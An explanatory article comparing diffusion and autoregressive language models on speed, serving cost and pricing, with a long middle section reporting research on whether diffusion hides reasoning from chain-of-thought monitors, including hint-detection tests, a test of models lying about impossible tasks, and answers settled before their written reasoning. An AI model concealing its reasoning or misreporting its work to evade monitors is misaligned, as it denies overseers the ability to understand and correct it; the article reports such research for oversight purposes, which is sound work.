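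The measure suits lossless speculative decoding, which keeps accuracy constant, so each additional token per pass counts in full. With the same example weighting, each additional token from DiffusionGemma would count for about 0.5 on competition maths, where the model keeps 78% of Gemma 4's score. The measure doesn't account for the time each pass takes, which is longer for diffusion than for plain autoregressive decoding.

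*d3LLM* also presents a method to improve the trade-off. The method trains a student model on correct answers with some tokens hidden or damaged, following the order in which a teacher diffusion model filled in its own answer. Like DiffusionGemma's second training stage, this is meant to preserve accuracy when the model finishes more tokens at once.

### Would a smaller autoregressive model do?

Since diffusion gives up some quality for speed, it also has to compete with smaller autoregressive models, which make the same trade. The DiffusionGemma team found its model faster than every Gemma 4 model, even when those models used MTP. However, Google designed the two smallest Gemma 4 models for phones, and the team notes that they run slower than expected on GPUs.

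Other model families may offer stronger competition. Qwen3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, scores 14 on Artificial Analysis' index, matching Mercury 2's best score and beating Mercury 2.5, though the same caution about index versions applies. If an H100 has to read all 9 billion weights at 8-bit precision for every token, it can generate at most about 370 tokens per second without speculation. A drafter that doubled this would bring the model to the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for Mercury 2.5. The Qwen service that Artificial Analysis tested delivered only 88 tokens per second, which again shows that commercial speeds are a poor guide to how fast a model could run.

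Small models are also improving quickly. Willison (2026) calls Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" because it matches GPT-5.6 Luna, which is presumably much larger. But if the Qwen model uses all 27 billion weights for every token, one H100 could generate at most 124 tokens per second without speculation and about 500 with an excellent drafter.

Measured speeds for small models with drafters are lower than the theoretical limits. In the comparison with Uno, an 8-billion-parameter autoregressive model matched DiffusionGemma's quality on some tasks, but at about half the speed. DiffusionGemma has reached 1,000 tokens per second on a single chip, which none of these small models has done.

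## Whether diffusion makes a model's reasoning harder to read

Switching to diffusion could also make a model harder to oversee. Reasoning models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers read it to find out why a model acted as it did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that operators typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text.

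The reasoning text is informative partly because models need it. A model can only get so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step (Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning text as an opportunity for oversight that may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

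Lossless speculative decoding leaves the distribution of reasoning text unchanged, so a monitor reading that text should catch the same share of problems. A diffusion model revises a whole block several times before anyone sees it, and could work through several reasoning steps during those revisions.

### How much computation happens out of sight

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with the original Gemma 4. Google DeepMind produced both models and the study.

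They began with *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of calculations a model can do, each depending on the one before, without passing through anything a person can read. For Gemma 4 this is roughly one forward pass, because every pass ends in a token. DiffusionGemma passes two things from one denoising step to the next: the 256 current tokens and, for each position, the self-conditioning vector

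s = Σ p(v) · e(v).

Here p(v) is the probability the model has just given to token v at that position, and e(v) is the list of numbers that represents v inside the network. People can't directly read a weighted mixture of up to 262,000 such lists the way they can read tokens.

If people can't read the vectors, all the denoising steps for a block count as one hidden chain. Engels and colleagues estimate that this chain is 28.6 times as long as Gemma 4's at the maximum of 48 steps. At the usual 12 to 16 steps, it would be about 7 to 10 times as long. If they can read the vectors, each step counts separately and the ratio falls to 1.1.

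The hidden chain grows with the number of steps, so the training that made DiffusionGemma fast by reducing its steps also shortened the chain. The version from the first training stage needed many more steps to write well, so it could do far more unseen computation.

### Reading the vectors

To test whether the vectors carry more than a few readable guesses, Engels and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma scored as well as with the original vectors on programming, competition maths and science questions when they kept either the top eight tokens or only those with a probability of at least 3%.

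Engels and colleagues then checked what the surviving tokens were, using 800 prompts from real conversations. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the earliest steps, matched or resembled a token that ended up at that position or within ten places of it. This test is fairly generous, because about a thousand different tokens can count as a match for each position, often including common words and punctuation. The top-eight version left many more tokens without a match in late steps. These are probably noise, because the model gives nearly all the probability to its first choice by then, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

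A follow-up post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, went further and kept only the most probable token. With the standard settings, the model often fell into loops. It performed well with a stricter acceptance limit and up to 96 steps, twice the standard limit, so the loops came mostly from the sampling method and the discarded information wasn't essential. However, this means the strongest evidence of readability comes from a version of the model that may be slower.

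The follow-up also found tasks where less probable tokens matter. In one, the model had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. When it was about to answer "G, J", the experimenters added some probability to H in the first position but kept G the most probable. One step later, the second letter had changed from J to K. DiffusionGemma can therefore calculate with an option it never writes down. But H was visible to anyone who looked at the vector, and the follow-up found no reasoning that was both complex and unreadable.

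### How well monitors do

Engels and colleagues also tested monitoring directly, using tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In a typical test, the experimenters add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether it changes the model's answer. A monitor then reads the response and tries to detect the hint's influence. In other tests, the problem requires a known theorem, and the monitor tries to find that theorem in the reasoning.

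Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which usually gives a monitor less evidence. However, only six of the twelve available test sets produced a usable comparison. In five of the others, at least one model hardly reacted to the change in the prompt. In the last, which tests whether a model lies about completing an impossible task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to detect.

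A bigger limitation is that the responses ran over many blocks. DiffusionGemma can't change a finished block, so from one block to the next it works like an autoregressive model and has to carry its reasoning forward as text. The tests therefore provide little evidence about reasoning that fits within one 256-token block, or about future models with longer blocks.

Engels and colleagues conclude in their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, that DiffusionGemma is "not significantly less transparent than Gemma". They don't extend this conclusion to diffusion models in general. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors are mixtures of token representations by design, and a different design or much more reinforcement learning could make them harder to interpret.

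### The answer that changed from −1 to −25

An arithmetic example in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* shows what a reader of the finished text can miss. Both models had to answer before giving their reasoning. The problem was 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², which simplifies to 7 × (11 − 3) − 81 = −25.

Gemma 4's visible correction is clumsy, but it shows that the model guessed first and calculated afterwards. DiffusionGemma's finished text gives −25 followed by the calculation, and omits the model's earlier answers, −1 and −15. A reader can't tell from this text alone whether the model derived the answer from the written steps or settled on it first and filled in the steps to match.

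Google's published trace doesn't settle this either, because it covers only the first 12 tokens of the answer. Engels and colleagues give a similar example that shows more of the process. Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, DiffusionGemma favoured 9 at the fourth denoising step, which would be right only if 400 counted. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In this case the written reasoning seems to have produced the correction.

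Diffusion doesn't always make a model's reasoning harder to read. In the Alignment Forum follow-up, researchers replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens at every denoising step to see how often the answer changed. On easy problems the answer rarely depended on the reasoning and had usually settled before it, while on hard problems it depended more on the reasoning and settled later. The written steps are therefore least reliable as an explanation where the model needs them least, which is reassuring for oversight. Autoregressive models can also write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached an answer, but when the reasoning comes first in the text, they at least generate it before the answer.

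An intermediate result can also disappear entirely from the finished text. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number's last digit was 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following terms and then replaced it with "Gold". An autoregressive model would have to keep the 3 in its internal calculations or write it somewhere in the text.

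These examples involve harmless arithmetic. There is no evidence that DiffusionGemma conceals its intentions this way. Engels and colleagues suggest training a version that does, so that researchers can study it.

### The order in which tokens settle

If tokens settled strictly from left to right, the finished text would at least record the order in which the model made its choices. Asaria and colleagues measured how far this holds for DiffusionGemma with a rank correlation, τ. For every pair of tokens in an answer, let C be the share in which the earlier token settled first, D the share in which the later one did, and S the share that settled in the same step. Then

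τ = (C − D) ÷ √(1 − S),

which is 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 if position makes no difference. The shares C and D below follow from the published values of τ and S.

| Task | τ | Earlier token first | Same step | Later token first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.51 | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| Completing short programs | 0.43 | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Writing short programs | 0.60 | 68% | 19% | 13% |
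| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 68% | 11% | 21% |
| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 13% | 72% | 15% |

Except in structured data, reversed pairs are much less common than pairs in the normal order. The order is also clearer over longer stretches. For school maths, τ rises from 0.59 between groups of four tokens to 0.91 between groups of 64. The order of a long answer is therefore a rough guide to what the model wrote first, but the order of words within a sentence is not.

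Even this describes only when the server first accepted each token, and the server later withdrew some of them. Asaria and colleagues also warn that left-to-right order doesn't prove that the model reasons from left to right. In one example from Engels and colleagues, DiffusionGemma predicted the length of its answer almost correctly after a single step, before it had settled on the words. When writing code, it often settled on the main logic before the variables that appear above it.

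Developers could make diffusion models finalise text from left to right, possibly without losing accuracy. The text would then better reflect the order in which the model chose its words, although its guesses about later words could still influence earlier ones. In *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026), diffusion models scored 3 to 46 points higher on school maths when they finalised tokens only at the left edge of the unfinished text, rather than wherever they were most confident. Finalising several tokens per step instead of one changed the scores by at most two points.

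### Logging the unfinished blocks

The server has every intermediate version of a block, so an operator could log them. vLLM passes on only finished blocks, so this would need extra code. The log should contain the model's most probable tokens at each step rather than the working block, which is full of random tokens early on.

The log would take little storage. Twelve steps of 256 tokens make 3,072 tokens per block. An average reasoning answer of about 4,000 tokens takes 16 blocks, so its log would be roughly 49,000 tokens, or about 150 kilobytes at three bytes per token. Reading the log would be the larger burden, because a monitor would have to process 12 times as much text as the finished answer contains, or 96 times as much if the log included the top eight candidates at every position. If the monitor had to approve each action before an agent took it, the extra reading would also use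 up some of the time that diffusion saves.

Engels and colleagues suggest leaving duplicates and tokens that resemble the final text out of the log. In the arithmetic example, the log would then need little more than the finished answer and a note that its first number had been −1 and then −15. They think this could even make a diffusion model easier to monitor than an autoregressive one, because the log would also include options that the model dropped. Nobody has tested whether monitors catch more with such a log.

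A monitor could also use the model's uncertainty to spot likely mistakes. Asaria and colleagues divided the school maths answers into three groups by how uncertain the model was when its tokens settled. The model got every answer right in the most certain group and 62% right in the least certain. Uncertainty didn't predict mistakes in short factual answers, so a monitor couldn't rely on it everywhere. Operators can also log an autoregressive model's probabilities, so this isn't an advantage specific to diffusion.

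### Staying autoregressive doesn't keep reasoning readable

Speculative decoding preserves the readability of the main model's reasoning, but that readability is already declining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. A model that is good at both can more easily hide from a monitor how it reached a decision.

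OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing improves as *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after its initial training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · log p(x₁, …, x_L)),

where L is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Developers work to lower this number because it generally makes models more capable, so part of the loss of readability comes from ordinary progress, with no change in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles more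 evidence for the link with perplexity and urges all frontier labs to publish their own figures.

Some architectural changes hide reasoning without using diffusion. A *looped* model runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each token. It still writes one token at a time, but with four loops its opaque serial depth would be roughly four times that of the same network without loops. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly such a model. Its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that its reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Looping may not be the cause, since Astra also differs from those models in other ways. Outside researchers have few ways to check. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found only one open model family, Ouro, that reasons well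 and lets researchers vary the number of loops.

These losses could add to those from diffusion. If better training lets a model do more in a single pass, a dozen passes between finished blocks would allow much more unseen reasoning than they do in DiffusionGemma. A frontier diffusion model would need its own audit, including tests of reasoning that fits inside a single block.

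## What frontier labs would gain and lose by switching

A company that serves language models can profit from faster generation in two ways. Producing more tokens per second on the same chips lowers the cost of each token, and delivering answers sooner lets the company charge more for them. Diffusion doesn't lower the cost on a full server, since DiffusionGemma fell behind Gemma 4 in total throughput at around 32 users. It can offer a large lab shorter waits, but whether they justify a switch depends on what customers pay for them and how else the lab could provide them.

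### What speed sells for

OpenAI prices GPT-6.2 Astra by how long the customer is willing to wait. A million output tokens cost $24 for background requests with an eight-hour deadline, $40 at standard speed, $80 in Fast mode and $120 in Ultrafast mode. The Ultrafast price will double to $240 in March 2027.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for that model, $40 in standard mode and $80 in fast mode. Speed cost more when Anthropic launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, at up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The table compares several of these services. The speeds are the sellers' own figures, and most are maximums.

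| Service | Speed relative to standard | Price relative to standard | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | 2.5 times | 6 times | $150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | $80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast mode | 8 times | 6 times | $300 |

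These figures imply a price for an hour of waiting. Let P be the standard price per output token, v the standard speed in tokens per second, m the price multiplier and s the speedup. An hour of generation at standard speed yields 3,600 × v tokens. Buying them at the faster rate costs an extra (m − 1) × P each and saves 1 − 1/s hours, so

price of an hour saved = 3,600 × v × P × (m − 1) ÷ (1 − 1/s).

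GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed is about 54 tokens per second, judging by OpenAI's claims for its Ultrafast mode, and its standard price is $20 per million output tokens. Fast mode customers therefore pay about $6.40 for each hour of waiting they save, not counting the higher price of input tokens. If GPT-6 Astra has a similar standard speed, its Ultrafast mode customers pay about $55 per hour saved. A programmer's employer would gladly pay $6.40 to save an hour and might pay $55.

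Even $6.40 may be too much for work that nobody is waiting on. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding agent recommends the faster setting for live debugging and rapid code changes, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. The market for faster tokens is therefore smaller than the market for all tokens, and its share could shrink if agents do more work unattended.

Labs can already supply much of this speed without changing the model. Anthropic's developer page *Fast mode* says the service runs the same model in a faster configuration but doesn't describe that configuration. Smaller batches alone could account for the speedup. In the earlier example of a 13-billion-weight model on eight TPUs, going from 64 users to eight made each answer three times as fast and each token 2.6 times as expensive. Charging double for 2.5 times the speed is close to that ratio, and a good drafter would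 reduce the cost.

### Faster chips for the same models

A lab can also gain speed by buying faster hardware. Cerebras builds a processor out of an entire silicon wafer and puts the memory next to the arithmetic units, so moving the weights takes much less time than on a GPU. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on these chips. The model was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so customers still had to give up some quality for speed.

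OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, running on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, 6.7 times as fast as the best GPU-based service. Artificial Analysis lists lower speeds for the diffusion models Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5.

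Such chips also weaken the case for diffusion because, like Apple's Macs, they leave less arithmetic capacity idle while they read the weights.

Supply is the main limit on this route. OpenAI opened the Sol service to a select group of customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew. For Codex-Spark, it warned of queues when demand is high. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that OpenAI's deal with Cerebras covers up to 750 megawatts of computing power, but OpenAI still calls GPUs the source of "the most cost effective tokens for broad usage". A lab without such a deal might find diffusion on ordinary GPUs more attractive.

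However, GPUs can also run an existing flagship model much faster. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that Astra's Ultrafast mode runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at up to eight times the model's standard speed. It credits "inference optimizations" but doesn't list them. By the earlier estimate, smaller batches and a good drafter could account for the entire speedup.

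### Who pays for diffusion today

Inception sells Mercury 3 to companies whose users notice short delays. RevisionDojo, a tutoring service, uses it to return hints and marked answers in about a second. Lorikeet handles customer support by chat and voice, and reports that the model beat others on speed and quality in early testing. TinyFish uses it for agents that browse the web, and Octen uses it for search on smart glasses, where writing the answer takes far longer than the 80-millisecond search. Three more companies use Mercury Voice, a version for spoken conversation. Inception chose these examples, so they show that there is demand but not how much.

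Among voice services, diffusion is most useful for those that want a model to reason before it speaks. All of these models write far faster than people listen, so the delay that matters is the wait for the first sentence. Without hidden reasoning, an autoregressive model has the advantage. Gemma 4 produces its first token a few milliseconds after reading the prompt, while DiffusionGemma needs about 160 milliseconds for 12 denoising steps before it can release any of a block. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, Gemma 4 with its weak drafter takes 3.3 seconds and DiffusionGemma takes 0.7.

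OpenAI is pursuing many of the same customers, suggesting Ultrafast for uses such as customer support, voice, shopping assistants and live research. A customer with difficult questions can buy a fast flagship, but one with simple questions and many users probably can't afford it. At standard prices, GPT-6.2 Astra's output costs 57 times as much as Mercury 3's. The fast modes leave a gap among the small, cheap models that are Mercury's real competitors. Anthropic doesn't offer fast mode for Sonnet or Haiku, and OpenAI lists Ultrafast prices only for versions of Astra and Sol.

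Such a customer can try Mercury with little effort, because it accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's models. RevisionDojo called it "a drop-in swap". For the same reason, the customer can switch just as easily to a faster autoregressive model if one comes along.

### What Mercury's price reveals about its cost

Mercury 3's list price is $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna a month earlier at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 0.27 cents on Mercury and 0.15 cents on Luna. The launch discount halves Mercury's price, making it 10% cheaper than Luna for this request. Inception's Ermon told Hiner that work under way could let the company keep the lower price permanently.

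If Inception isn't selling at a loss, its prices rule out diffusion being hugely expensive to serve at 1,000 tokens per second. They don't establish that diffusion is cheaper, because Luna and Mercury may differ in much besides the method, and each company chooses its own profit margin.

OpenAI's recent prices have followed its costs only loosely. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. It disclosed two specific savings, a 20% lower cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. Even if these multiply and apply fully to Luna, they lower its cost by only about 30%. Earlier improvements or a lower margin must explain the rest. With GPT-6 Luna, the price of a million output tokens fell again, from $1.20 to $0.50, a twelfth of Luna's $6 price less than two months earlier.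 The price of Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Astra is another example, since it will double on a date that OpenAI fixed in advance.

Diffusion models are not yet priced much below the cheapest autoregressive models, though prices can't show which method is cheaper to serve.

### What conversion would cost

A lab wouldn't have to start from nothing. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* puts the whole conversion of Gemma 4 at less than 10% of the tokens used to train the original model. As a made-up example, take a trillion-weight model that uses 30 billion weights per token and learned from 30 trillion tokens. Its conversion would take up to 3 trillion tokens. Training needs about six operations per active weight and token, so

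6 × 30 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹² = 5.4 × 10²³ operations.

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and would need about 375,000 hours, or $750,000 at $2 per hour. The actual cost would be several times higher, because denoising adds extra passes, the model has to generate its own answers during reinforcement learning, and some attempts would fail. It would still be a small expense for a frontier lab.

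Recovering the lost quality could take much more training. During DiffusionGemma's first stage of training, each doubling of the amount raised scores by roughly the same number of points. The team stopped with the model still well behind Gemma 4.

For flagship models, the loss on agent tasks matters most. On three tests in which a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, DiffusionGemma averages 56% and Gemma 4 averages 68%. DiffusionGemma's retrained weights score 60% when they generate autoregressively. So about 8 of the 12 points come from retraining and 4 from generating by diffusion, whereas on maths and science diffusion accounts for more of the loss. Better training data for agents might recover much of the 8 points.

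Small losses in reliability can cancel a speed advantage over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins the whole attempt, and the agent starts again until it succeeds. If reliability per step falls from 99% to 98%, the share of attempts that succeed falls from 37% to 13%, and the average number of attempts needed rises from 2.7 to 7.5. The less reliable model must then be 2.8 times as fast to finish in the same average time. A diffusion model that is 2 to 3.5 times as fast would therefore have little room for lower reliability, although real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, which makes the penalty smaller.

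Reinforcement learning needs new methods too. The usual approach scores an answer and then shifts the model's weights in the direction

score × ∇ log p(answer),

which makes good answers more likely. An autoregressive model provides log p(answer) exactly, as a sum with one term per token, in a single pass over the finished text. A diffusion model can reach the same answer through an enormous number of different sequences of half-finished blocks, and the true probability is the sum over all of them. Nobody can calculate that sum for a long answer, so developers rely on approximations or use a different training goal. Results may not carry over either. Reinforcement learning often improves ordinary models by making them reason at greater length, while DiffusionGemma's training made its answers shorter.

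Serving software is probably a smaller obstacle. A diffusion server has to mix denoising and caching passes in one batch. The check for whether each block is finished also has to run on the chip, because waiting for the host processor would slow every step. Google and vLLM have published working code for this, though it isn't tuned for large batches. Coding agents can now do much of the tuning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, under human direction, rewrote and optimised production code for its own chips.

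A lab that switched would also have to redo its safety evaluation. OpenAI ran its standard evaluations even on Codex-Spark, a smaller relative of a model it had already tested, before releasing it. A lab that introduced diffusion with a new generation of models would have to run most of these tests anyway, so the extra work would be auditing the reasoning hidden inside a block. If that audit went badly, the lab might have to abandon the switch after paying for it.

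### Long agent runs, training and scarce chips

Agents are the best argument for much faster generation, because they call the model again and again and each call waits for the last. But they also wait for tools, for the network and for the model to read new input. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, writes 400 tokens in each and spends another three seconds per step on everything else. Starting from GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed, the whole run would take:

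| Generation speed | Time spent generating | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens/s (standard) | 12.4 min | 17.4 min |
| 134 tokens/s (2.5 times as fast) | 5.0 min | 10.0 min |
| 429 tokens/s (8 times as fast) | 1.6 min | 6.6 min |
| 750 tokens/s (14 times as fast) | 0.9 min | 5.9 min |
| 1,500 tokens/s | 0.4 min | 5.4 min |

An eightfold speedup saves almost 11 minutes. Increasing the speed further, to 1,500 tokens per second, saves just over one more minute. That extra minute would matter more if the other delays shrank, and labs are working to reduce them. While preparing Codex-Spark, OpenAI cut the overhead of each exchange between user and server by 80% and halved the time to the first token. An agent that writes much more per step would also gain more from diffusion.

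Labs also wait for text during reinforcement learning, which uses large batches of practice answers. Diffusion suits these batches badly at first, but it would be much faster near the end, when only the longest answers are unfinished and the chips have few requests to process. However, the practice answers have to come from the model being trained, so a lab can't use a separate diffusion model to write them for an autoregressive one. An exact drafter avoids that problem, and Uno's developers report that theirs made such training up to 40% faster.

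A shortage of chips mostly favours autoregressive models, because a lab with more customers than capacity wants the most tokens per chip, which on a full server requires large batches. A shortage of memory favours them less clearly. An answer that finishes in a fifth of the time occupies its KV cache for a fifth of the time, so by Little's law the server holds only a fifth as many caches at the same request rate. Speculative decoding also frees memory this way, though less of it, and uses much less arithmetic per finished token than diffusion. Diffusion could therefore have the advantage only where a server runs out of memory well before arithmetic capacity, as in the earlier long-context example.

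### What labs have done so far

Google has worked on text diffusion for longer than most. The DiffusionGemma team traces its block-by-block writing method to an unpublished manuscript from June 2023. Google previewed Gemini Diffusion in 2025 and released DiffusionGemma in 2026, both as experiments. Its developer documentation describes diffusion as "strictly aimed at consumer-facing, low-concurrency local use". Despite this research and a strong interest in fast, cheap models, Google relied on speculative decoding for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial model.

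Ant Group has developed both kinds of model. Google measured Ant's diffusion model, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, at 375 tokens per second on eight B200 chips. Ant's autoregressive model, Ling-3.0-flash, was faster on four Blackwell chips, even on real maths problems. The models and tests differ too much to show which method is faster, but Ant reached its highest published speed without diffusion. DeepSeek keeps its V4 models autoregressive and speeds them up with DSpark.

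OpenAI reportedly changed the architecture of GPT-6 Astra by looping its layers rather than adopting diffusion. Hiner observed in October 2026 that many leading labs use diffusion for images and video, while most have bet on bigger conventional models and faster chips for text. Hiner also thought diffusion models could match traditional frontier models within a year. Mercury 3 is comparable to the big labs' small models, so the quality of diffusion models would have to rise very quickly for that to happen.

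### Three forecasts

Flagship agent models will probably stay autoregressive through 2027, with better draft models, some of them based on diffusion. Their customers pay mainly for reliability, and those who want more speed can already buy 2.5 to 14 times the standard speed from an unchanged model. This forecast assumes that diffusion models will remain somewhat worse than autoregressive models trained on the same budget. Labs would have a strong incentive to switch if one of them trained both kinds from scratch with the same data and compute, and the diffusion model proved equally reliable as an agent and kept its speed advantage with long contexts and dozens of users per server.

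Small, fast diffusion models will probably still be used in tutoring, search, support and voice services that need some reasoning within a second or two. Mercury 3 already has customers there, and a few points of quality matter less on easy tasks. This assumes that providers of small autoregressive models keep running them in large batches to hold prices down. If Luna or Haiku had a fast mode that ran at 500 to 1,000 tokens per second for two or three times their usual price, Mercury would lose much of its advantage, because those models would still be cheap.

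Whether *on-device models* adopt diffusion will likely depend on the type of device. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card usually serves one user and has plenty of idle arithmetic capacity, which is ideal for diffusion. A compressed DiffusionGemma fits in 18 GB of graphics memory, and the software company Unsloth measured up to 2,000 tokens per second on an RTX 6000. Developers can adapt the model to a narrow task with two A100 chips, and some have already adapted it for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports. Diffusion could become common for this kind of use fairly soon, unless someone builds a much better drafter for models of this size.

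Phones have less memory and arithmetic capacity, and for Gemini Nano Google kept the model frozen and added a drafter. Battery life could eventually be a reason to switch to diffusion. DiffusionGemma does about 13 times as much arithmetic per finished token as plain generation, but reads only about a quarter as much weight data, because each pass yields so many tokens. On a phone chip where moving data uses most of the energy, a small diffusion model could be faster and use less energy.
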